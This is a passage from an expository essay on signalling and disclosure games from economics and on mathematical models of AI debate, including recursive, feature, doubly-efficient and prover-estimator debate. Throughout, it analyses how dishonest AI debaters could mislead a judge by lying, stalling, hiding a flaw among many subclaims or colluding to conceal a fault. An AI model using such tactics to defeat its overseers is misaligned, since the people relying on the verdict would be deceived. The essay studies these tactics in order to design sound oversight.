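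A simplified version shows why. Suppose the scale has no upper or lower limit, raising the judge's estimate by one unit is worth 1 to the sender, and exaggerating by *e* costs the sender 5*e*². Senders gain by exaggerating more until *e* reaches 0.1, so every sender overstates by 0.1. A judge who knows this subtracts 0.1 and is right every time. The senders still bear the cost of exaggerating, and none would gain by stopping, because the judge would subtract 0.1 from an accurate report too. In Sobel's terms, these reports are lies that deceive nobody, though a judge who took them at face value would overestimate by 0.1 every time.

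Real scales have ends, which prevents full separation in Kartik's model. Senders near the top have no room to exaggerate, so some of them send the same highest message whatever the cost of lying. Reports come close to the truth as that cost rises, but as it falls towards zero, claims become extremely inflated and many more senders choose the highest message. A debater's stated confidence cannot exceed 100%, so if the cost of lying is low, a judge should expect many debaters to claim certainty and should learn little from those claims.

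Kartik's senders all face the same schedule of lying costs. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) lets senders differ both in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were watching, and in their skill at gaming the signal. The observer wants to know the natural action. In Frankel and Kartik's slides for *Improving Information*, gaming ability covers skill at manipulation, willingness to cheat and how much the sender stands to gain. A high score may then come from a good sender or a skilled manipulator, and differences in lying costs no longer separate the two neatly.

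Suppose a debater's score is its natural quality plus the stakes times its gaming skill, where quality and skill are independent and have equal variance. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance in scores when the stakes are 0.5, half when they are 1, and only 20% when they are 2. Frankel and Kartik prove more generally that when the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the signal becomes more informative about gaming skill and less informative about natural quality. Showing the signal to additional observers can also make it less informative for the existing ones. They also consider having the observer commit in advance to reacting less strongly to the signal, which reduces the reward for gaming it. This commitment is unnecessary where the signalling game already has a separating equilibrium.

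This is a serious problem for training on approval, because training strengthens the incentive to do well on whatever the judge scores. A feature that correlates with truth in ordinary writing, such as detail or careful hedging, may be much weaker evidence of truth once debaters have learned that it helps them win.

### What could make lying costly for an AI debater

An AI debater doesn't get tired, and it loses nothing by wasting an hour unless its reward penalises time spent. Several things might still serve as the signalling cost.

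One is effort, because a model might have to search longer for a convincing false argument than for a convincing true one. Experiments would have to show how much longer. Even a large difference can stop mattering under enough optimisation. Suppose one in ten of a model's true arguments would convince the judge, but only one in a hundred of its false ones. With ten draws, the model finds a convincing true argument 65% of the time and a convincing false one 10% of the time. With 500 draws, it finds either almost every time. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each draw would preserve some of the difference.

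A word limit imposes the same cost on both sides, so on its own it fails Spence's condition. Lachmann and colleagues use an imaginary language to show why a fixed cost per word cannot work in general. Its speakers ask relatives for one, two or three goats, rabbits or apples. The word "two" would have to cost enough to stop someone who needs one goat from asking for two, but then nobody would ask for two apples. The cost has to attach to the whole claim and depend on whether it is true. A word limit may help the liar if a false claim takes ten words to make and a hundred to refute, though it could hurt a liar whose story needs a long defence.

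Penalties for exposure do depend on the truth, provided that the judge can tell when a lie has really been exposed. If it sometimes mistakes true claims for lies, honest debaters are penalised too. Suppose that *K* = 3 and that an honest debater always wins unless the judge wrongly condemns it, which happens with probability *f*. The debater then expects 1 − 4*f*, so if *f* is above 25%, it would rather concede than tell the truth. Lachmann and colleagues find the same effect in animal signals, where misreading leaves honest signallers worse off. Heavy penalties therefore suit claims that the judge can check reliably, and do harm for other claims.

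A judge also has to decide which falsehoods to punish. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a dealer selling a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. A buyer who was told "30" will be angry on learning the truth, but one who was told "10" probably won't be, although both figures are equally wrong. In a debate, the judge most needs to penalise false claims that favour the debater's own side.

Loss of credibility is a penalty spread over time. Spence remarks that signalling costs take the place of reputation for people who, like most job applicants, enter the market too rarely to build one. A debating model may take part in millions of debates, but each one usually starts with no record of its earlier lies. Reputation would matter only if the judge could see such a record and the training counted later losses. If exposure lowered a debater's payoff by 0.3 in each of its next ten debates, *K* would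 be 3. Within a single debate, a judge who catches one false claim can discount everything else the debater has said, so a needless lie is risky even for a debater who is right.

Lachmann and colleagues point out that when an animal signal is costly to produce, selection favours senders who find an easier way to produce it, but senders cannot lower a cost that receivers impose. Penalties and lost credibility therefore have an advantage over effort. A debater in training likewise cannot control *K*, but it can lower *q* by learning which lies its opponent fails to expose and its judge fails to recognise.

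## Models of rival advocates whose evidence can be checked

Penalties and effort can discourage lying, but a sender limited to verifiable evidence can deceive the judge only by leaving things out. Economists call these situations disclosure games, and one of their earliest results was that a suspicious judge can make withholding evidence pointless.

### Why silence can reveal everything

Suppose a seller holds a test report that rates a product from 1 to 5, with each rating equally likely. The seller may show the report or withhold it, but cannot alter it. The judge is a buyer who pays more when they think the rating is higher.

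If the buyer takes silence to mean an average product, with a rating of 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 will show their reports. The silent sellers then have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A buyer who realises this lowers their estimate to 2, so sellers with a 3 show their reports too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also show their reports. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing theirs, and the buyer treats silence as a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

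Milgrom (1981) proved the general result in *Good News and Bad News*, with an argument he credits to Sanford Grossman. In equilibrium, the buyer never underestimates a seller, because an underestimated seller would show everything. A buyer who interprets silence correctly is also right on average across all sellers, so the buyer can't overestimate any of them either.

The result holds only if the buyer draws the worst conclusion from silence. If the buyer always reads silence as a 3, sellers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent and are judged better than they are. Experiments can test whether real people are suspicious enough. The buyer must also know that the seller has something to withhold. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

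Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when the buyer can't verify whether a seller has a report, sellers with bad reports can stay silent and pass for sellers who have none. Suppose half of all sellers have no report and their products are average. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 then stay silent, and the buyer values a silent seller's product at about 2.6. This is more than the hidden products are worth and less than the average of 3 for sellers without a report. If 90% of sellers have a report, the buyer values a silent seller's product at about 1.7, and only sellers with a 1 hide their reports. Similarly, someone who defends a program without showing a test on negative numbers may be hiding a failure, or may never have thought of running that test.

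Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In equilibrium, the seller presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A judge who has time for three test scores out of ten, and sees 9, 8 and 8, should assume that the other seven are at most 8. A judge who reasons this way isn't fooled by the selection, but still can't tell whether the missing scores are 8s or 2s.

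### What a rival adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between senders brings out all the relevant information. They found that when the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge needs less sophistication and less prior knowledge. Suppose a competitor also holds the test report and wants the buyer's estimate to be low. A naive buyer who always assumes an undisclosed rating is 3 is now right in every case. The competitor shows the report if the rating is 1 or 2, and the seller shows it if the rating is 4 or 5, so if neither shows it, the rating is 3.

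Competition alone does not generally protect a judge who is naive or badly informed. Two roofers may compete fiercely on price while neither tells the homeowner that the roof is sound, because both benefit if the homeowner believes the job is necessary.

*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) found that senders also need surprisingly little ability to prove things when the judge knows only that the senders' preferences conflict. *Language and Economics* (Lipman, 2002) gives an example in which a judge has to set damages at a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The plaintiff wants a high figure and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low one and can prove that any particular wrong figure is wrong, but cannot directly prove which figure is right.

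If the judge hears two messages from the defendant and none from the plaintiff, the evidence may rule out only two of 1,000 possible figures. Suppose instead that the plaintiff names a figure and the defendant replies once. The judge awards that figure unless the defendant disproves it, in which case the judge awards 1. The defendant will disprove a figure that is too high but accept one that is too low, so the plaintiff names the right figure. The judge therefore does better than with 500 messages from the defendant alone. The plaintiff gives no evidence, but naming a figure determines which one the defendant must disprove to lower the award.

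Lipman calls the general rule "believe unless refuted". Senders speak in turn, each claiming a state of the world and presenting evidence for it. The judge provisionally accepts a claim until someone refutes it and supports a different one. If the judge were about to reach a false conclusion, some sender would prefer that the judge believe the truth. That sender could refute the false claim and replace it with the true one, which nobody could then refute. The judge can follow this rule without knowing each sender's preferences.

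Some false claims are impossible to refute, so the rule also includes a burden of proof. No number of successful tests can disprove the claim that a program fails on some input, so whoever makes that claim must produce the input. The formal proof also assumes refutability, which means that whenever the truth makes available some evidence that contradicts a false claim, at least one such piece must also be enough to support the truth. Lipman considers this condition weak. It holds, for example, when senders can prove that a company earned certain profits but cannot prove that it has no others hidden.

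### Naive, biased and error-prone judges

In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) present an idealised model of a civil trial in which the jury may be prejudiced and may treat each side's hand-picked evidence as a random sample. In the model, the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

For example, suppose 60% of potential witnesses support the plaintiff and the rest support the defendant, and each interview costs 1. Finding a favourable witness then costs the plaintiff 1.67 on average and the defendant 2.5. Each side calls only favourable witnesses, and the jury divides 250 between the two sides in proportion to how many each has called. In equilibrium the plaintiff calls 36 and the defendant 24, so the plaintiff gets the correct share of 60%.

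If the jury starts with a prejudice worth ten witnesses to the defendant, the defendant saves money by calling 14 witnesses instead of 24, and the plaintiff still gets 60%. This correction works because the facts themselves make favourable evidence cheaper for one side, so nobody has to impose a difference in cost. It fails if the prejudice is worth 40 witnesses. The defendant then calls nobody, and the plaintiff's share falls to about 48%.

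Rivals may also agree on the evidence and disagree about what it means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court case in which each side proposes an explanation of the known evidence, and each explanation implies a level of damages. The court tries to pick the explanation under which the evidence is more likely. If the court always ranks the two correctly, both sides propose the best explanation, because an exaggerated one would lose to a slightly more modest one.

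A court that makes mistakes gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. If the two explanations have likelihoods *L*₁ and *L*₂, the first wins with probability

*L*₁^*λ* / (*L*₁^*λ* + *L*₂^*λ*),

where *λ* measures the court's accuracy. An explanation four times as likely as its rival wins 50% of the time when *λ* is 0, 80% when it is 1 and 94% when it is 2. An extreme explanation wins less often but pays more when it does win. Froeb and colleagues found that the court's decisions are then biased towards the side with the more extreme and less likely explanation. The bias disappears as the court becomes more accurate or the evidence accumulates. Judge capability therefore matters even when both sides have all the evidence and nobody can forge any of it.

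### When the judge has little time to listen or check

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, looked for the best rules for a debate with room for only two arguments. Five aspects of a question each favour one debater or the other, which gives 32 possible combinations. The judge wants to side with the debater favoured by most of the aspects. A debater argues by revealing one aspect in their own favour, and cannot misreport it. Researchers later used a similar set-up, called feature debate, to model AI systems.

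If one debater makes both arguments and the judge accepts any two, the judge errs in ten of the 32 combinations. The best rule for one debater requires either two of aspects 1, 2 and 3 or both 4 and 5, which reduces the errors to four. When both debaters reveal one aspect at the same time, the best rule gives an expected total of five errors. When the second debater can answer the first, the best rule gives three.

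| First debater reveals | Second debater wins only by revealing | What the first argument implicitly claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Aspects 1 and 2, and any third |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | Aspects 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | Aspects 3 and 4, and any third |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | Aspects 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | Aspects 1, 4 and 5 |

Under this rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 counts as an answer to the other, although all five aspects carry equal weight. Lipman explains this by treating the first argument as a claim about several aspects, and the second debater has to refute that claim. The judge still errs when the only aspects favouring the first debater are 1 and 2; 3 and 4; or 1, 3 and 5.

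People seem to judge counterarguments in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students how best to answer evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok, given equally good evidence that it had improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that answering with a different city would sound like admitting that Manila had got worse too.

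A simple version of this habit can lead to more errors than hearing only one side. If the judge requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region, the judge errs in seven combinations, compared with four under the best rule for a single speaker. But the judge never errs if the first debater may claim three aspects without proof and the second wins by disproving any one of them. The debaters then have to prove at most one aspect between them.

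*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a sender with no opponent and a judge who can check only one aspect of the sender's claim. Suppose the claim has two aspects, each with a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the judge should accept if the values add up to at least 1. A judge who always checks the first aspect, and accepts if it is at least a half, errs 25% of the time. If the sender chooses which aspect the judge checks, and the judge accepts if that aspect is at least two thirds, the error rate falls to 17%, the lowest any rule can achieve.

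The judge cannot avoid all errors because senders with unjustified requests can copy the claims of senders with justified ones. Suppose one sender has a justified request, and two others have unjustified requests that each match it on a different aspect. Either of the two can make the same claim as the justified sender. Whichever aspect the judge checks, the judge must either reject the justified request or accept one of the unjustified ones, so the probabilities of error on the three requests add up to at least 1. With two aspects, a judge using the best rule still errs at most a third of the time.

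Sometimes the judge should choose at random which evidence to check. Suppose two witnesses have each given one of ten equally likely accounts, and a lawyer claims that they contradict each other. Neither account alone can show whether there is a contradiction. Under the best rule, the lawyer states both accounts and the judge checks one at random. The judge then errs 5% of the time, compared with 9% under the best rule without randomisation, because a lying lawyer does not know which account the judge will check.

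### When senders can falsify evidence

Vaccari (2023) notes that a judge can rely on well-informed rivals if they would lose more by misreporting than they could gain. Evidence proves less when it can be forged. Lipman points out that if people can forge house deeds, a deed shows only that either the person named has owned a house or someone forged the deed.

Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, study an arbiter who can hear both parties to a dispute, one of them or neither, when parties can distort evidence at a cost. They find that each party distorts less when both testify than when it testifies alone. With the costs and benefits from the simplified version of Kartik's model, a party testifying alone exaggerates by 0.1. If two opposed parties testify and the arbiter averages their reports, each party's exaggeration has half the effect, so each exaggerates by 0.05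 and the two exaggerations cancel out.

In this example the parties also spend half as much in total on exaggeration, but a second hearing may add costs. Emons and Fluet's arbiter cares about both accuracy and procedural costs, and hears both parties when the fixed cost of testifying is low, one when it is intermediate and neither when it is high.

A judge may also be able to design the test a sender has to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, found that if senders can secretly falsify the test's inputs, the best design sets a stricter standard than the one the judge cares about. Suppose the judge wants to approve programs with a reliability of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely. Approval adds 1 to the sender's payoff, and making a program look more reliable by an amount *d* subtracts 2*d*. If the pass mark is 0.5, nearly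 every bad program can profitably cheat. If the pass mark is 1, cheating is profitable only for programs above 0.5, so the judge approves the right ones, although good programs have to exaggerate to pass.

The best tests also approve some senders who fall short, which gives them less reason to cheat. If exaggeration costs only *d*, nearly every program can profitably fake a perfect score. The judge could instead approve each program with a probability equal to its score. A program at 0.3 would then gain 0.7 by faking a perfect score but spend 0.7 doing so, so it has no reason to cheat. If bad programs report honestly, the judge wrongly approves an eighth of all programs instead of half. Good programs can still exaggerate to guarantee approval at no net loss. Perez-Richet and Skreta showed in a 2018 version of the model that the best test gives the judge at least half the value of full information.

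### When competition does not reveal more

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) models senders who start with no private information. Each decides what to investigate, and the judge sees the results. Gentzkow and Kamenica asked when competition is certain not to produce a less informative outcome than collusion, whatever the senders want. Their condition is that each sender must be able, given the others' choices, to bring about any more informative outcome alone.

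The condition fails when pieces of evidence are useful only in combination. Suppose the right answer depends on whether two measurements agree, and each sender can publish only one of them. Both senders would benefit if the judge learned the answer, and they would publish both measurements if they could coordinate. But if each expects the other to publish nothing, neither has a reason to publish, because one measurement alone is useless. A debater who can produce both measurements doesn't have this problem.

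Competition can also leave some information hidden. In *Attraction versus Persuasion*, Au and Whitmeyer (2018) modelled firms that compete for customers by advertising how much a visit will reveal about their product. The firms provide full information if expected quality is high enough or competition is fierce enough. Otherwise they choose at random how much to reveal.

Making claims easier to check doesn't always help either. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models one sender who addresses many people, each of whom can verify the message with some effort. More people check a message that would shift their beliefs a long way, so when checking becomes easier, the sender does best by making the message less informative.

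### Assumptions that an AI debate may break

Lipman's general result assumes that all debaters know the truth and can present the same evidence. Two copies of an AI model may nearly meet this assumption, but they may also both miss the same fault. Suppose half of all programs are correct, the defender always says that the program works, and the opponent finds the fault in 80% of faulty programs. An unrefuted claim that a program works is then true five times in six. A judge who doesn't know how often opponents miss faults can't tell how much to trust such a claim.

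Whether a debater can forge evidence depends on the judge's tools. For example, a debater can invent the results of an experiment that the judge cannot repeat, but not the output of a program that the judge runs.

Differences in skill can bias the verdict even if all the evidence is genuine. In the contest over witnesses, a plaintiff who could interview witnesses at half the defendant's cost would get 75% instead of 60%. Two copies of the same model are equally skilled debaters in general, but one side of a question may still be easier to argue.

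Finally, the debaters might collude. Aköz and Samsonov (2025) model senders who bargain with each other over what the receiver will learn. Debaters in a zero-sum game have little to bargain over, but they could both benefit from saving effort or from a shared goal besides the verdict. If both wanted to hide a flaw from the judge, neither would expose it, just as two roofers competing for a job would both avoid telling the homeowner that the roof is sound.

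## Mathematical models of debate between AI systems

Judges in economic models usually have to weigh a handful of facts, but an AI system's answer may depend on millions, and its judge may have time to check only one. Researchers use mathematical models of AI debate to study when two opponents can lead such a judge to the fact that settles the question.

### Narrowing a dispute to one check

Suppose the question is what the numbers from 1 to 8 add up to, and the judge has time to add two numbers but not eight. The answer is 36, and a liar says 37. The rules require the liar to also state the sum of each half of the list. The true sums are 10 and 26, so the liar has to misstate at least one, and says 10 and 27. The opponent picks the second half. The liar must now give a sum for 5 and 6 and a sum for 7 and 8 that together make 27. The true sums are 11 and 15, but the liar says 11 and 16. The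 opponent picks the 16, and the liar says that the last two numbers are 7 and 9. The opponent picks the 9, the judge looks at the list and finds an 8, and the liar loses.

The opponent made three choices, and the judge checked three small additions and one number. Doubling the list's length adds one choice, so a list of a million numbers needs about 20. A debater who says 36 and divides it truthfully is safe, because whichever half the opponent picks will be correct.

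Irving and colleagues use this method to count the primes in an enormous range. Testing one number is quick, but there are too many to test them all. Alice states how many primes lie in the whole range and in each half. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half until only one number is left for the judge to test.

They also prove a general result about which questions debate can settle. An amount of time or memory counts as reasonable here if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A judge working alone can answer questions that take a reasonable amount of time. If one debater supplies a proof, the judge can also answer questions whose proofs take a reasonable time to check. Each further exchange extends the range of questions, and if the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle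 every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns. Nobody can examine every possible game, but a novice can find the answer by watching two perfect players play one game and counting the score.

The theorem assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error and that both debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. Optimal play matters even in the small example, because the liar would have won if the opponent had made an addition error and picked the first half, where the judge would have found nothing wrong.

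### Feature debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives a framework for analysing when the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. In this framework, the debaters know the state of the world, and the error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. A debate is truth-promoting if the error is zero in every possible world and every equilibrium, and *ε*-truth-promoting if the error never exceeds *ε*.

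Feature debate, Kovařík and Carey's simplest model, resembles the game in which players revealed pixels of a handwritten digit. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is also a number between 0 and 1 and depends on some of those features. It could be the probability that a program is correct, for example. In each of *N* rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The model does not allow debaters to misreport a feature, on the assumption that the opponent would point out the lie and the judge would check it and penalise the liar.

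The judge in this model starts with the right probabilities for every possible world and updates them correctly on each feature it sees, but it ignores that the debaters chose which features to show. A debater's payoff is how much closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate than its opponent's answer is.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the debate is truth-promoting. Either debater can reveal all of them in its *N* turns, whatever the other does, which makes the judge's estimate exactly right. A debater who gives the true answer can therefore ensure that no other answer beats it.

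If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features and each debater can reveal only *N*, a debater who gains from the judge's ignorance won't reveal the missing one. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error can then be as high as 1, the maximum. For some questions, the average error is one half.

### Questions that defeat a short debate

Suppose a two-round debate is about whether three features are all 1, just as a program might be correct only if it passes three tests. All three are in fact 1, but the debater arguing for "yes" can reveal only two of them, and the opponent uses its turns on irrelevant features. If the judge thinks each feature has only a 1% chance of being 1, its final estimate for "yes" is 1%, because the third feature is still hidden. Both debaters can foresee this, so both answer 1%, which gives an error of 0.99. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because proving "yes"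 takes three facts while the other side only has to avoid helping.

Now suppose the question is whether an odd number of the features are 1 (their exclusive-or). If each feature is as likely to be 0 as 1, the judge stays at 50% until it has seen all three, because the last one could reverse the answer. Both debaters therefore answer 50%, which is off by 50 percentage points in every world.

The outcome for the same question changes if the judge thinks each feature has a 1% chance of being 1. The judge's estimate starts at 3%, jumps to 98% when a debater reveals that one feature is 1, falls to 1% after a second such reveal, and would reach 100% after a third. The judge is confident at every stage but keeps changing its mind, so the debater who speaks last gets nearly the verdict it argues for.

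A dishonest debater can also stall. Suppose a program relies on a library with a rare bug, and an equally rare patch makes the bug harmless. The judge had no reason to consider either. When the dishonest debater reveals the bug, the judge's estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the patch. This restores the estimate but leaves the honest debater with one turn fewer. With enough objections of this kind, the dishonest debater can use up the honest debater's turns, and it needs fewer objections if each takes several facts to answer.

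Debate does much better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Three facts favour "yes" and multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2. Two favour "no" and divide the odds by 4 and 2. Each side uses its strongest fact first, so the odds are 2 to 1 after one round and 4 to 1 after two. After three rounds they are 8 to 1, which is the correct figure given all the evidence.

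The error after any round depends only on the difference between the evidence each side has left. If the debaters present their strongest facts first, no later fact can be stronger than the last one from the same side. The judge can therefore stop early once the losing debater could not catch up even if all their remaining facts were as strong as their last one.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing whether a debate has gone wrong by checking how much the outcome depends on who speaks last. The table applies this test to these examples after two rounds.

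| Question | Estimate if "no" speaks last | Estimate if "yes" speaks last | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all three features 1? (each 1% likely) | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Is the number of 1s odd? (each 50% likely) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Is the number of 1s odd? (each 1% likely) | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| Independent evidence | 80% | 80% | 89% |

In equilibrium, debaters may give any answer between the two estimates, so at least one permitted answer is wrong by at least half the gap. A large gap therefore reliably indicates that debaters can give a very wrong answer. A small gap is only weak evidence that their answers will be accurate, since the first two questions have small gaps and still produce large errors.

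A debate can also come close to the truth without covering every feature if most features have little effect on the answer. Suppose the first feature can change the answer by at most a half, the second by at most a quarter, and so on, and each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature. Kovařík and Carey's bound then implies that the error after 100 rounds is below a thousandth.

Feature debaters can only reveal facts, which makes their debates long. They would need eight rounds to guarantee the right sum for the eight numbers, whereas the recursive debate needed three choices. The recursive debate was shorter because the claim "the second half adds up to 27" covers four numbers at once and commits the liar to something the opponent can attack. Kovařík and Carey consider such commitments critical to the success of debate, although their simple model leaves them out.

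### Obfuscated arguments

Committing the liar to a claim helps only if the opponent can find the false part. In the example of the eight numbers, the opponent could find it by adding. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the false part with reasonable effort.

Suppose a liar divides a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but not which subclaim is false. If it must challenge one subclaim and picks at random, it picks the false one 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, the judge examines a true subclaim and rules for the liar.

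*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) takes an example from Barnes about whether a number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two enormous primes. Fast tests can show that it is not prime without finding either factor. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime, divide the possible smaller factors into 100 ranges, and say of each range that it contains no factor. Ninety-nine of those statements are true. To find the false one, the opponent would have to work out roughly where the factor is, which may take far longer than either debater has. A judge could run the fast test here, but many questions have no such shortcut.

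The honest debater has to do all the work of refuting the argument, while the liar can produce it with little effort and without knowing where the flaw is. This is a counterexample to the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

Changing what the judge accepts as a refutation doesn't obviously help. If the judge let the opponent win by saying "there is a mistake in here somewhere, but I can't find it", a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, correct argument. The result would be a pooling equilibrium, where the judge can't tell honest opponents from dishonest ones by what they say. The judge could also check more steps, but it would have to check 50 of the 100 to catch the liar half the time.

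### Doubly-efficient debate

One way around the problem is to restrict debate to arguments in which an honest opponent has enough computing power to check every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) does this by treating a task as a long computation in which some steps require a person's yes-or-no judgement. The debaters can predict those judgements accurately but are free to lie about them.

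Such a task may not need a second debater. Complexity theorists proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem if the judge can question it. However, the proof requires a precise mathematical definition of the problem and fails if the computation consults a black box. Human judgement is a black box, since nobody can write down a formula for whether a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that making provers compete restores much of what is lost in this case.

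In the simplest protocol, people always give the same answer to the same question:

1. The first debater writes out every step of the computation.
2. The second debater names a step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on.
3. The judge checks that step against those entries, asking a person if the step calls for a judgement. If the step is correct, the first debater wins, and otherwise the second does.

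If the computation has *T* steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which is not much more than the task itself takes. The number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* is. The name refers to the efficiency of both the honest debater and the judge. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

Obfuscation fails here because the second debater can carry out the same computation and point to the first entry that differs. But the protocol covers only tasks where a person could in principle have checked the entire record. It doesn't cover the claim that an enormous number has no factor in a given range if the only available record tests every candidate in that range.

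The judge doesn't have to read the whole record. In a procedure called cross-examination, it can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. This makes it harder for a lying debater to keep its story consistent, because no copy has seen the others' answers.

People also disagree, so a second protocol treats each human judgement as a draw from a distribution. Suppose an AI system is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and its instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The first debater leaves out a study and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. The second debater can then stop the debate. If it does, the judge polls people, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. If the second debater lets the claim stand, the debaters combine random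 numbers to choose an answer with the stated probability, so that neither controls the choice. The computation then continues.

This protocol requires the final result to be insensitive to small errors in those probabilities. An average of many people's answers meets this condition because a few mistakes barely change it, but a test of whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because one mistake reverses the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure sensitivity by *K*, the largest factor by which an error in the individual probabilities can grow in the final one. They prove that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, using a number of human judgements proportional to *K*². With 101 independent repetitions, the majority verdict would favour the honest side about 98% of the time.

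A fixed number of judgements may still be large. With *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million human samples to settle one dispute. A tighter proof would presumably need far fewer, but the theorem describes how the required resources grow and gives little indication of how much a real debate would need.

Both protocols assume that the judge carries out its check correctly and that human judgements, or their distribution, define the right answer. If most people are fooled by a bad study, then by this definition the right answer is that the study is good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to human judgements that are wrong on some questions.

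### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses obfuscation in arguments where the honest side can't locate the flaw. It gives the two debaters different jobs. A prover divides the original claim into subclaims, and an estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true, so the estimator never has to say which one is false. The prover picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. The debaters receive rewards in every round.

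In the earlier example of an argument with 100 subclaims and one hidden falsehood, the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 99%. To show that the estimator is badly wrong, the prover would have to point to the false subclaim. It can't, because every subclaim it could pick looks 99% likely to be true to the prover as well. Not knowing where the flaw was previously protected the prover, but here it prevents the prover from challenging the estimator. If the prover hides the flaw again one level down, the estimator's probability is off by at most one in 10,000.

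This works even if the estimator has no more computing power than the prover. In the earlier recursive protocols, a liar could require its opponent to solve a problem that neither could solve.

However, an estimator can also assign a low probability to a true argument. Suppose a true conclusion needs all 100 steps to hold, and the estimator again gives each one 99%. If the steps are independent, the conclusion looks only 37% likely. Each estimate is only one percentage point too low, an error that is very hard for the prover to demonstrate.

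An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post introducing the protocol, that stability roughly means the argument does not hinge on arbitrarily small changes in the estimated probabilities. They say the protocol relies on the existence of stable arguments for its usefulness but not for its safety. If a true claim has no stable argument, the prover may fail to establish it, but the rewards still discourage dishonesty, so the judge would learn less without being misled more. I think that is an improvement over ordinary recursive debate, but its value depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which the theorem does not show.

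One way to make an argument stable is to support each subclaim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. If each of five pieces is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. The forum note *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* considers the case where all the pieces share a blind spot. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, so checking them one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. But they are all wrong together, so the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, even with a thousand pieces. The note invites others to check its reasoning, but this part is simple arithmetic, and the original paper already lists verifying independence as an open problem.

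### How much of a debate the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures a judge's time by how many bits of the question and transcript the judge must read. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that guarantees a correct verdict.

Adding eight numbers shows how the judge can read so little. Adding them in pairs takes seven additions. The first debater writes down all seven results, and the opponent names the addition that is wrong, which takes three bits because there are only seven to choose from. The liar who said 37 has to get at least one addition wrong, for example by writing that 7 and 8 make 16. The judge reads only the opponent's choice and the three numbers in that addition.

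Computer scientists break computations into simple operations called gates, each combining two bits into one. If a problem takes *s* gates, the opponent can name a gate in log₂ *s* bits, and the judge then reads three bits, the gate's two inputs and its result. This makes log₂ *s* + 3 bits in total, or about 23 for a million gates.

The main theorem extends this to PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint of reasonable size added for each question length. These are exactly the problems for which the number of bits grows at most logarithmically with the question's length. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. One debater writes out the computation the judge would have done, the other points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks only that place.

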